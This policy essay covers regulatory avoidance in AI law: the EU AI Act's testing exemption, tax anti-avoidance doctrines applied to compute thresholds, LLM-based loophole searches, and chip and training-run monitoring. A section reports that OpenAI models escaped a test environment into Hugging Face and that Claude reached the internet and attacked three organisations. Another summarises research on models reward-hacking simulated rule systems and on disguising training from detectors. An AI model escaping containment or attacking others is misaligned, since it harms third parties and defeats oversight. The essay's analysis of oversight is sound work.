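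The Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo borrows a test for what counts as scientific from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes controlled laboratory experiments with less than a tonne of a substance a year from research aimed at making a product. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study how models deceive people would be exempt, while a system that automates the development of stronger commercial models would not. The distinction is sensible, but a developer would prefer the much broader definition in EU data-protection law, which includes technological development and privately funded work.

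| Activity | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before any release or use | Generally exempt | Large developers need a plan that covers the security of unreleased models |
| Use by the company's own staff | Disputed | Large developers must assess catastrophic risk and send the state summaries |
| Supply to customers | Full duties | Public report before release |

### The dispute over escaped agents

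In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

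The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry thinks this clearly covers what happened. He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company put an agent into service when the agent escaped during development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, also includes an unnamed Commission official's reply that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some customers affected by the Hugging Face incident were in the EU.

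Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, agrees with Scannell that the exemption probably applies. He adds that the duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of models already on the market, so there was no clear way to report this one. But Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. That suggests the Commission thinks some testing accidents are reportable.

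The Act's text supports the companies' position on ordinary testing, because its duties depend on release rather than harm. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose to gather data, which describes a planned trial better than an accident. The Commission may have a stronger argument in its own guidelines, which treat a company's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle. If an escaped model was built on one already on sale in Europe, the duty to assess and reduce its risks may have begun before the test.

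Both readings would leave a gap. If the exemption covers escapes, the most dangerous tests are the least regulated, since developers test a model's strongest abilities before release. If the official is right, coverage depends partly on luck, because the same escape would fall outside the Act if it harmed only American companies with no European customers. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. A similar duty to report any escape from a test environment would apply whether or not the model was for sale, and regardless of whom it harmed.

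Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No authority has yet found that either company broke the Act.

### Do strict rules drive AI companies abroad?

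A rule based on sales gives an AI company little reason to move to another country, because the rule still applies after the move. Opponents of regulation often warn that it will drive companies abroad, and this is more plausible for a rule based on where people work. If the EU adopted Pistillo's reading, for example, a laboratory could avoid some duties by keeping its best internal systems away from its European staff, and might then hire fewer researchers in Europe.

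Chinese companies that train abroad are a useful test of whether burdensome rules make companies relocate, because American chip controls are much more burdensome than any safety law now in force. ByteDance and Alibaba moved computing to Southeast Asia but kept their headquarters in China. They could easily rent chips elsewhere, but not move tens of thousands of employees and most of their customers. Manus did move its headquarters, but it was a young company with far less to leave behind.

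Companies also tend to stay where skilled workers are. The economist Enrico Moretti found that ten urban areas had about 70% of America's computer-science inventors, and that inventors produced more patents when they worked in larger clusters. A laboratory that left San Francisco would have to persuade its researchers to move too, and those who refused could find work at a rival nearby. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California over opposition to the company's restructuring, though OpenAI said it had no plans to leave.

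The evidence is less reassuring for small developers. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found that the EU's data-protection law caused about a third of the apps in Google's app store to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Most of the apps that left had few users, so even a modest compliance cost could exceed what they earned. Their developers mostly dropped the apps rather than moving to another country, but Europeans still lost access to them.

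Legislators should give less weight to a frontier laboratory's threat to leave a large market over a reporting duty than to a small company's warning that it will drop a product. High compute thresholds already exempt most small companies from the heaviest duties. The greater risk with frontier laboratories is that they will stay but move particular activities out of a rule's reach, by training on rented chips abroad, delaying a European release or keeping a model for their own use.

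## Writing rules that cover routes nobody has used yet

Legislators can write clauses against rented chips, delayed releases and internal use because companies have already tried all three. To cover routes nobody has tried, a law has to either state its purpose or give an official the power to extend it later. Tax authorities have worked on this problem for about ninety years.

### Rules and standards

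Lawyers call a precise command a rule and a broad one a standard. For example, a duty to notify the regulator when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP is a rule, while a duty to notify it when a model could match the most advanced ones is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. A rule usually costs more to write because the legislature has to work out in advance what the law will require. A standard costs more to use because each company has to work out what it requires before acting, and a court may have to do so again afterwards.

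Suppose a rule costs $3 million to write and $10,000 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs $500,000 to write and $100,000 each time. The rule is cheaper in total from the 28th case onward. Hundreds of developers need to know whether they are above a compute threshold, so a rule with a fixed number makes sense. A new way around the threshold may come up only a few times, so a standard is cheaper for those cases.

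A precise limit also lets people who want to avoid it know exactly how far they can go, so Nvidia could design its H20 chip to fall just below one. Because a standard has no exact boundary, cautious people, including honest ones the legislature never meant to stop, keep well away from conduct it might prohibit.

*An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines* (Weisbach 2002) treats broad doctrines as a way to make reported income respond less to tax. If a tax rise would reduce reported income by $100 million, including $60 million through relabelling, a doctrine that blocked half the relabelling would limit the reduction to $70 million. Weisbach concludes that this makes the tax system more efficient. But courts can't identify avoidance perfectly, so the doctrine also distorts what taxpayers do.

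Pistillo and Villalobos point to a standard that California considered in a May 2024 draft of SB 1047. The draft covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. This would have kept up with better algorithms, but developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training. The final bill used fixed figures for compute and cost instead.

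### Doctrines against avoidance

The American doctrines go back to a 1935 Supreme Court ruling against Evelyn Gregory, who had set up a company for six days to turn a dividend into a more lightly taxed capital gain. The Court accepted that people may try to pay less tax, but asked whether what she had done was "the thing which the statute intended" (quoted in *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era*, 2023).

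The economic substance test grew out of cases like Karl Knetsch's. In 1953 he borrowed $4 million from an insurance company at 3.5% to buy the same company's savings bonds, which grew by 2.5% a year. He paid $140,000 in interest to gain $100,000, a loss of $40,000 before tax. But at a tax rate of 80%, deducting the interest would have saved him $112,000. The Supreme Court disallowed the deduction because he stood to gain nothing of substance apart from the tax saving. CBPP's *ACA Repeal Would Embolden Tax Avoidance* explains that Congress later strengthened the test, which targets transactions with no economic effect or no business purpose except avoiding tax.

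O'Reilly argues in *Economics and Economic Substance* that the test has no basis in economics, because a deal that makes money only after tax does not necessarily waste resources. A subsidised wind farm may be one example. Similarly, a developer that trains a smaller, weaker model only to stay under a threshold has no business reason for doing so, but still reduces the danger. An AI version of the test should therefore depend on whether the change reduced the danger, not on whether it made commercial sense.

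Under the step-transaction doctrine, courts treat linked steps as one transaction. The Minnesota Tea Company wanted to pay its creditors from the proceeds of a sale, but would have owed tax on any money it did not distribute to shareholders. So it gave the cash to its shareholders, who had agreed to pay the creditors. In 1938 the Supreme Court treated this as a direct payment to the creditors. The doctrine requires only evidence of a single plan, not the fixed time window or common owner that a bank's aggregation rule uses.

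A general anti-abuse rule is broader still, because it lets a tax authority deny the benefit of any transaction, whatever its form. Cowx and Kerr (2020), in *The general anti-avoidance rule*, noted that researchers had largely overlooked such rules even as more countries adopted them. Britain's 2013 rule applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before using it. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel rejected a scheme that rewarded employees with gold.

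EU law has a similar principle that applies beyond tax. A German company, Emsland-Stärke, exported potato starch to Switzerland, collected an export subsidy and sent the starch straight back. In 2000 the EU's highest court held that a company could lose such a subsidy if the deal defeated the purpose of the rules and the company had artificially created the conditions for payment.

Judges don't always apply broad doctrines consistently. In *The substantive canons of tax law*, Choi blames tests that are based on the taxpayer's facts and leave out the statute in question, which some judges then consider anyway. Choi would treat the doctrines as presumptions that the statute's text or purpose can rebut. This works better if legislators state the purpose in the law, which is easy to do in an AI bill.

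### Making people disclose their schemes

Britain's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) system, which began in 2004, requires promoters of certain schemes to describe them to the tax authority, generally within five days of starting to offer them. Officials give each scheme a number, which clients put on their tax returns. The law identifies schemes by "hallmarks", such as a promoter's wish to keep the method secret or a fee that depends on the tax saved.

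The EU's DAC6 directive of 2018 applies the idea to cross-border arrangements. Advisers generally have 30 days to report, and member states share the reports. If professional secrecy prevents a lawyer from reporting, the duty can pass to another adviser or the client.

Disclosure gives officials earlier notice. Somebody who used a scheme in April 2004 might not have filed a tax return showing it until January 2006, so with a five-day disclosure deadline, officials could learn of it more than a year and a half sooner. Disclosure can also lead to a quick change in the law. In February 2012, after Barclays disclosed two schemes, the Treasury announced legislation to block both and said they would have cost more than £500 million.

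There is weaker evidence that disclosure generally closes schemes sooner. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2012 that promoters had disclosed more than 2,000 schemes and that the tax authority credited the system with helping it change the law many times. But promoters were still disclosing over 100 new schemes a year, and officials had a backlog of about 41,000 cases. These figures don't show how long the schemes would have lasted without disclosure. The European Court of Auditors criticised member states in 2024 for doing too little to check and use DAC6 reports.

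Companies can also avoid disclosure itself. Since 2010, large American companies have had to report an uncertain tax position to the IRS if they set money aside for it in their accounts. The accounting researcher Erin Towery found that companies responded by setting aside less money, without claiming fewer tax benefits.

### What AI law has and lacks

| Tool in tax law | Closest counterpart in AI law | What is missing |
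|---|---|---|
| Economic substance | None in the laws on models | A test of whether a change reduced the danger |
| Linked steps | The EU's cumulative compute count | A clause for separate companies that follow one plan |
| General anti-abuse rule | A US ban on acting with intent to evade export rules; the EU's abuse principle | A clause for lawful avoidance in the US, and a ruling on AI in the EU |
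| Power to update | The Commission's powers over models; the US power to add countries | The same power for a regulator in California |
| Scheme disclosure | None | The whole system |

The European Commission can respond to a new route in two ways. It can designate a single model that falls below the compute threshold. This power resembles a standard, because the Commission weighs several criteria listed in an annex to the AI Act, but it applies only to models that officials have noticed. The Commission can also change the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. A delegated act changes the rule for everybody and gives developers a new number to plan around.

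In the JRC study, Heim and his co-authors recommend reviewing the threshold regularly. They also suggest counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters, and then listing exceptions. Under this rule, any new kind of training counts until somebody exempts it, whereas a list of what to include would miss it until somebody updated the list.

The US Commerce Secretary can add countries to the chip-licence list without writing a new rule, which lets officials respond when chip diversion moves from, say, Malaysia to a neighbour. This power does not address new methods of diversion within a country already on the list. California's officials can only recommend changes to the definitions in SB 53, so the legislature has to pass each change.

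A disclosure system for AI would first have to define which schemes must be reported. Hallmarks could include a plan to stop training no more than 10% below a threshold, a contract that splits one training job across several cloud providers, or an adviser's fee that depends on the client staying unregulated. Developers would have to report schemes, as would law firms and cloud brokers, because frontier laboratories can design schemes with their own lawyers. Reports should be due before training starts, since nobody can recall a model once its parameters have spread.

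Disclosure should not count as an admission of wrongdoing or as official approval. US tax law creates a useful incentive to disclose by setting the penalty for a transaction without economic substance at 20% of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed it and 40% if not. The regulator also needs the power to change a definition quickly, or it will only collect descriptions of gaps it can't close.

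### Testing a draft

Drafters can find many gaps in a law before it takes effect. They write down the law's purpose, then look for ways a developer could change each thing the law counts and still defeat that purpose. They estimate what each change would cost the developer, rank the changes from cheapest to most expensive, and amend the text to close the gaps.

An invented rule requires developers to notify the regulator before releasing a model whose training run used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Its purpose is to inform the regulator, before anyone uses the model, of any model as capable as one trained from scratch with that much compute. A developer plans a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which costs about $22 million on rented H100s running at half speed. Complying would cost $5 million. The extra costs below are also invented and are net of any savings on training.

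| Words that the developer works around | Change that defeats the purpose | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| "training run" | A second run continues the first, with each just under the limit | $0.1 million |
| "a developer" | An affiliate does the second half of the training | $1 million |
| "training run used" | The model trains with half the compute and learns from a stronger model's answers | $3 million |
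| "floating-point" | The chips do most of the work with whole numbers | $10 million |
| "training" | The model trains with half the compute and reasons longer over each answer | $29–62 million in the first year |
| "releases" | The developer uses the model only internally | Nothing, or all its sales |

The range for longer reasoning comes from Pistillo and Villalobos, who estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can cut training compute by about 99%. If the same trade-off holds for small changes, a developer that halves its training compute needs 2 to 2.8 times as much inference. A developer with an inference bill of $40 million a year would then spend an extra $40–73 million on inference and save $11 million on training.

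Three changes cost less than the $5 million needed to comply, and using the model only internally costs nothing if the laboratory never planned to sell it. The drafter can cover the first two changes by counting operations across a model's whole lineage, regardless of who did the training. To cover internal use, the drafter can replace "releases" with "releases or uses for anything except testing".

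The compute a model saves by learning from a stronger one is harder to count. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for a saving of up to tenfold when a developer reuses a model, so a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could count as 2 × 10²⁵. This rule is simple, but it would overstate the abilities of many distilled models. Capability tests for distilled models above 10²⁴ FLOP would work better.

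Switching to whole-number arithmetic costs more than complying, but the drafter can still rule it out by adding "integer or" before "floating-point", as Executive Order 14110 did. The drafter can leave the longer-reasoning route open, because nobody would spend $29 million to avoid a duty that costs $5 million to meet. Legislators will have to reconsider that choice if they later use the same definition for a ban.

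The drafter then needs to check how the amended text affects honest developers. A university that uses 10²¹ FLOP to adjust an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would now have to notify. The drafter could exempt additions below 10²⁴ FLOP, but a company could then make ten additions of 9 × 10²³ FLOP each, so the limit should apply to the total added since the last notified version. Each amendment needs the same checks, until the cheapest remaining way around the rule costs more than complying.

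### Searching for gaps with language models

People checking their own draft for gaps tend to miss the ones they didn't think of while writing it. In December 2022 the law professor Andrew Blair-Stanek and the computer scientists Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed "Shelter Check", an AI system that would search tax law for avoidance strategies. According to *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), the aim was to let researchers, the IRS, Congress and the courts find these strategies before accountants and lawyers did.

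In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) based their first large test on 36 known American tax schemes. They gave models the relevant law, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview worked, as did 7 from Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new.

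The models were worse at recognising failure. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues replaced a step in each scheme so that the scheme would fail, Claude 4 still judged 20 of the 36 viable, and OpenAI's o3 judged 12 viable. A regulator who had a model check its own suggestions would therefore waste a lot of time on false leads. If experts charged $1,000 an hour and spent two hours on each of 200 suggestions, their checking would cost $400,000.

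Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, asked lawyers to plant serious flaws in real statutes, for example by narrowing a definition so that a later ban no longer covered much. The best of six models found 10% of the flaws, with a margin of error larger than the result. Models got no credit for finding flaws other than the planted ones. The models dated from the first half of 2025 and were well behind those of late 2026, so the low score is weak evidence of what a regulator could find now.

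Liu, Mou and colleagues had more success with a different method in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026). They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations with later amendments removed. They rewarded a small open-weight model for getting good outcomes under each set of rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. On average, its strategies exploited 61% of the gaps that the real amendments had closed.

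The model may have read about some of those loopholes during its original training, so the 20 systems set in fictional worlds are a better guide to an unpublished draft. In those systems, asking the model for many strategies found 61% of the planted loopholes without reward training, compared with 52% after it. A regulator can therefore start with repeated prompting, which is much less work. However, reward training on the historical rules carried over to the invented ones, and in the best case it beat training directly on the invented rules by more than 15 points.

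The experiment also shows why quick amendments fail. After each successful strategy, Liu and colleagues added a clause against it, for up to 100 rounds. Many clauses banned only one visible form of the mechanism behind a strategy, so later strategies often used the same mechanism in a form the new wording allowed. Raising penalties as much as twentyfold delayed the first discovery but barely changed how many loopholes the model eventually found. The simulation leaves out courts and public anger, so it can't show how real companies would respond to penalties.

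Liu told Science that more powerful models might find more loopholes, according to ThePrint. Legislators should therefore use AI to search a bill for loopholes before publishing it, because companies can run the same search afterwards. Formal methods may help with short, numerical rules. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that finds avoidance schemes in tax rules that somebody has already translated into a formal model, though translating a whole statute would take a lot of work.

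Human experts still need to judge the results. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) cites research in which some models gave unstable answers to up to half of a set of legal questions, even with identical wording and settings meant to remove randomness. Letting models write the amendments also carries a risk. *AI-Generated Law* (2025) warns that whoever directs the drafting could hide favours in thousands of special cases. The same search for gaps could help find such favours if somebody independent of the drafters runs it.

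### Limits on broad powers

Broad rules can surprise people who thought they were complying. The British law that followed Barclays' disclosure applied one of its changes to transactions from the previous three months. Backdating discourages a rush to act before a rule takes effect, but a developer can't undo the training of a model. A fairer rule would require developers to report existing models immediately if a new definition covers them, and give those developers several months before heavier duties begin. Developers could also ask the regulator for a ruling in advance, and the regulator could publish its answers without names.

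Legal uncertainty hurts small developers most. A run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $110,000 on rented chips, so a $100,000 legal opinion on a vague clause would nearly double the cost. An anti-avoidance clause could exempt developers that use less than 10²⁴ FLOP, counting their affiliates' work toward the total so that a large company can't qualify by splitting itself up.

Discretion also gives politicians something to trade or to use against opponents. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths, and it could also add a country to the chip-licence list, or leave one off, during a trade dispute. Written criteria, published reasons, expiry dates and a right of appeal would make such uses harder. An independent panel like Britain's would also help, but it would make decisions somewhat slower.

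Some gaps are not worth closing. Suppose one model escapes notification every two years, and finding it would require 300 small developers to keep detailed logs at $20,000 a year each. The logs would cost $6 million a year, or $12 million for each extra notification. A regulator could probably learn more by spending that money on testing models already public. If the rule instead banned models that could help somebody make a pathogen, $12 million to find each one would be cheap.

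## Watching for activity that has moved

A regulator has to keep watching after a rule takes effect, because companies may start to use a gap that legislators left open because using it seemed too rare or too expensive to matter. The change often won't appear in the figures the regulator already collects. If fewer Nvidia servers go to Malaysia, for example, Malaysian customs records can't show whether the others went to Vietnam instead.

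### A procedure for each limit

The regulator can start from the drafters' list of substitutes and look for the earliest sign each one would leave. For example, a developer that plans to split a training run among its affiliates has to set them up and sign contracts for chips months before any model exists, so company registers and cloud contracts would show the change much earlier than a list of released models would.

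Someone other than the regulated company often holds the data needed to tell whether activity has moved. For example, the EU's AI Office can question a model's provider, but the cloud company knows how many chips each of the provider's affiliates rented. If nobody records such figures, the regulator should ask someone to start before the rule takes effect, because it needs earlier figures to know what is normal.

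The level that triggers a review should depend on how much the figure usually varies. Suppose a country imports an average of 1,000 AI servers a month, with a standard deviation of 100. If the figures follow a bell curve and the regulator reviews every month above 1,200, chance alone will trigger a review in about 2.3% of months. A regulator watching 50 such countries would open about one unnecessary review a month. Raising the level to 1,300 would cut that to less than one a year, but an extra 200 smuggled servers a month would then go unnoticed in most months.

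All of this directs attention to places where the regulator already expects trouble. To learn what it is missing, it also has to check some cases at random. If a share m of all cases break the rule and an inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 2% of the chips on a data centre's inventory are missing, checking 150 random serial numbers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. Random checks are much worse at finding rare violations. If one site in 1,000 hides a training run, checking 150 random sites gives only a 14% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 checks.

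Random audits also show a regulator which of its other figures it can trust. In an experiment published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and four co-authors worked with Denmark's tax authority to study more than 40,000 tax filers. Auditors thoroughly examined a randomly chosen half. They found almost no evasion on income that an employer or bank had also reported, and a lot on income that only the taxpayer had reported. An AI regulator might find a similar difference between compute figures that a cloud company confirms and figures that come only from the developer.

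### Registries and location checks

A chip registry records the serial number, owner and location of each chip. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed one in 2023 to help catch smugglers. Keeping the records would take little extra work, since manufacturers already number their chips and sellers already write invoices. But an owner who has sold chips to a smuggler can leave them on the list, so the registry's accuracy depends on inspections. The closest equivalent in the November 2026 chip rule is the monthly reporting on chips that go to American companies in the five listed countries.

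A location check can replace some visits. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's distance from the server can be at most:

distance = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Slow networks can cause false alarms by making a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. The check therefore works as long as nobody can copy the chip's key.

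The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a House committee approved the Act by voice vote in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026) cited several sources who expected the Senate to add the Act to the annual defence bill. The Act was still under consideration for that bill in mid-November.

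The chip industry's trade group has publicly questioned whether this would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, notes that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says that staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions. Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. Customers choose whether to install it, so it can help an honest operator find stolen chips but won't expose an operator that sells them to smugglers.

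The bill might not lead to any electronic checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) says the committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among about four methods, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do, because an operator who knows when an audit is coming can prepare for it. The department would also have up to a year after the law passes to impose the requirement. If Congress passed it this December, chips could be exported without any such protection until late 2027.

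Even a perfect location check would find only chips that have moved. It would not have flagged the 36,000 chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia, because they would have stayed where they were supposed to be.

### Satellite images and electricity records

Large data centres are hard to hide. ByteDance's planned cluster would have needed about 72 megawatts, at 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, along with cooling equipment visible from above. Epoch AI uses satellite images to help estimate the capacity of the world's largest sites. The images also give early warning of new sites, since construction begins many months before the chips arrive.

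Small sites are harder to spot in satellite images. The largest cluster of H100s that fits under the November rule's threshold has 758 chips and needs about 1 megawatt, no more than a large office building. The images also can't show who rents the chips or what they compute. They are useful for checking what a country or a large company claims to have built, but not for finding a customer that rents small amounts of computing power in many places.

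Electricity records have similar limits, though they may soon improve in the United States. Modern Action's *FERC ordered reliability rules for data centers and other large computing loads* (2026) reports that federal energy regulators told NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the grid, to propose rules for registering these large computing sites by 31 December 2026. The rules are meant to keep the grid stable, but the records could also help export officials notice new American data centres that serve Chinese companies, if the records name the owners and the Commerce Department can legally see this information.

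### Banks, cloud companies and informants

A bank that finances a data centre learns about it before the chips arrive, and usually wants to know which tenants will pay the rent. Banks reportedly paused loans after the November rule, which suggests they knew which projects had Chinese tenants. Since 2023, FinCEN and BIS have asked American banks to add a keyword to suspicious activity reports about export-control evasion so that investigators can find those reports. This costs the government little. But banks file many reports that lead nowhere, and a Malaysian bank that lends to a Malaysian data centre doesn't report to FinCEN.

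Cloud companies know more than banks about how much computing a customer uses. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model, but had not finished the rule when the Biden administration ended. Such reports would probably be less reliable than Danish employers' wage reports. An employer gains little by hiding an employee's wages, but a cloud company could lose a customer worth hundreds of millions of dollars by reporting that customer. A regulator should therefore check the reports against other evidence, such as the number of chips the cloud company bought.

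Informants can reveal what the other methods can't, including whether a company split up its rentals on purpose. The Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner reports in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) that the Senate passed a bill in May to create a BIS programme that encourages people to report illegal exports. Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act* adds that it would pay informants, keep their identities confidential and protect them from retaliation.

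The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, has run a similar programme for over a decade. It pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. In the year to September 2024 it received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid awards to 47 people. The awards usually concern tips from earlier years, so dividing awards by tips doesn't give a success rate, but the figures show that such a programme has many tips to sort through. If BIS also paid awards out of fines, an employee who exposed a shell company with no assets might get nothing.

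### Recognising training from hardware signals

None of these methods shows what a chip is computing. Researchers have tried to infer this from the chip's physical behaviour, without looking at the customer's code or data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Collecting these readings once a second doesn't slow the chip noticeably. Rahman and Tajdari cite a more detailed monitoring method that makes jobs take at least 13 times as long.

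They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, covering AI training, inference and other work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts runs into types, and tested it on runs it had not seen. It correctly identified 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others as training.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the classifier still works when somebody tries to hide the training. They tried 20 kinds of disguise, each time leaving one kind out of the classifier's training data and then testing the classifier on it. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but on the hardest kinds it was 43–87%. Somebody hiding a large run would look for the disguise that worked best rather than pick one at random, so a regulator should plan around the lowest figures.

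The classifier also has to be trained on hardware similar to the chips it will monitor. Versions trained on one model of data-centre chip were more than 90% accurate on another, but those trained on consumer graphics cards were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. The largest test used eight chips at once, so the results may not apply to clusters with tens of thousands.

A cloud company can trust these readings because its customers don't control the software that collects them, but the owner of a data centre could send a regulator false ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 AI models and 25 other programs, and built a detector that distinguished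 training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of four attempts to disguise training as inference. They tested the detector on each attempt after leaving that attempt out of its training data. It still recognised three of the four at least 99% of the time, and the other 48–88% of the time. An extra rule raised the lowest figure to 98%, but they designed the rule after seeing how that attempt worked, so a new attempt might evade it more often. The probe also requires physical access to each chip it monitors.

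The attempts to disguise training cut its speed by roughly 28% to 69%, so the same training would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time. If the same losses applied to a large run, hiding one that normally costs $22 million would add about $9 million to $50 million. That is too much to pay to avoid a $5 million reporting duty, but a developer might pay it to get around a ban. Detection methods that miss some disguised runs can therefore still help to enforce a light rule.

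### Why most alarms are false

Because hidden training runs are rare, even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent sites. Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 sites and 10 of them hide a training run. The detector catches 95% of hidden runs and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites. It will produce 9 or 10 true alarms and about 100 false ones. If b is the share of sites with a hidden run, s is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged site is hiding something is:

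bs / [bs + (1 − b)f]

In this example, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or about 9%. Catching all ten hidden runs would raise that share by less than half a percentage point. Lowering the false-alarm rate or adding a second signal would raise it far more.

Suppose inspectors visit a site only if a second detector, equally accurate but with unrelated errors, also flags it. About 9 of the 10 hidden runs would trigger both detectors, but only about 1 of the 100 false alarms would remain.

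| Test | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| One detector with the rates from Rahman and Tajdari's ordinary runs | 9.9 | 306 | 3% |
| Two detectors with unrelated errors | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Two detectors, where half the first one's false alarms also fool the second | 9.0 | 50 | 15% |

The hardware readings and the power probe would be a poor pair because both respond to the chip's power draw, so an innocent job that registers as training on one may well do so on the other. A customer's bills or the number of chips at the site would be a better second signal because they have different sources of error. If only 500 of the 10,000 sites had enough chips for a large run, and all ten hidden runs were among them, ignoring the other sites would cut the false alarms to about 5 without losing any true ones.

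Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a site each day, about 97% of innocent sites will have at least one false alarm within a year. The regulator should act only if an alarm persists for days. A large training run lasts for weeks, so it would usually still be running by then.

### What to watch after the November 2026 rule

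BIS can use this procedure from the start with the November rule on rented chips. It was already reviewing overseas rentals in August, so it probably has some figures from before the rule. It should not use figures from early November as a baseline, because Chinese companies were rushing to reserve chips then.

The months after the rule will also be unusual. Shipments already on their way on 19 November can finish under the old terms until 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI, and existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get licences. The second quarter of 2027 will probably be the first period that BIS can fairly compare with the year before.

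The review levels in the table are suggestions and are not part of the rule.

| What to watch | Who holds the data | What should trigger a review |
|---|---|---|
| Size of rentals to Chinese-owned customers | Data-centre operators | One customer's rentals exceed 12 million TPP across all operators, or many rentals fall between 10 and 12 million |
| New companies that buy or rent chips | Company registers, banks and server makers | A company less than a year old orders more than 750 H100s or their equivalent |
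| Claims to the exemption for recommender systems | Operators and their customers | A customer's claimed share is well above its share before the rule |
| Shipments to countries not on the list | Customs agencies and server makers | Imports of expensive servers rise much faster than imports of ordinary ones |
| Training inside China | Chip resellers, satellite companies and Chinese laboratories | The price of restricted chips in China rises while foreign rentals fall |

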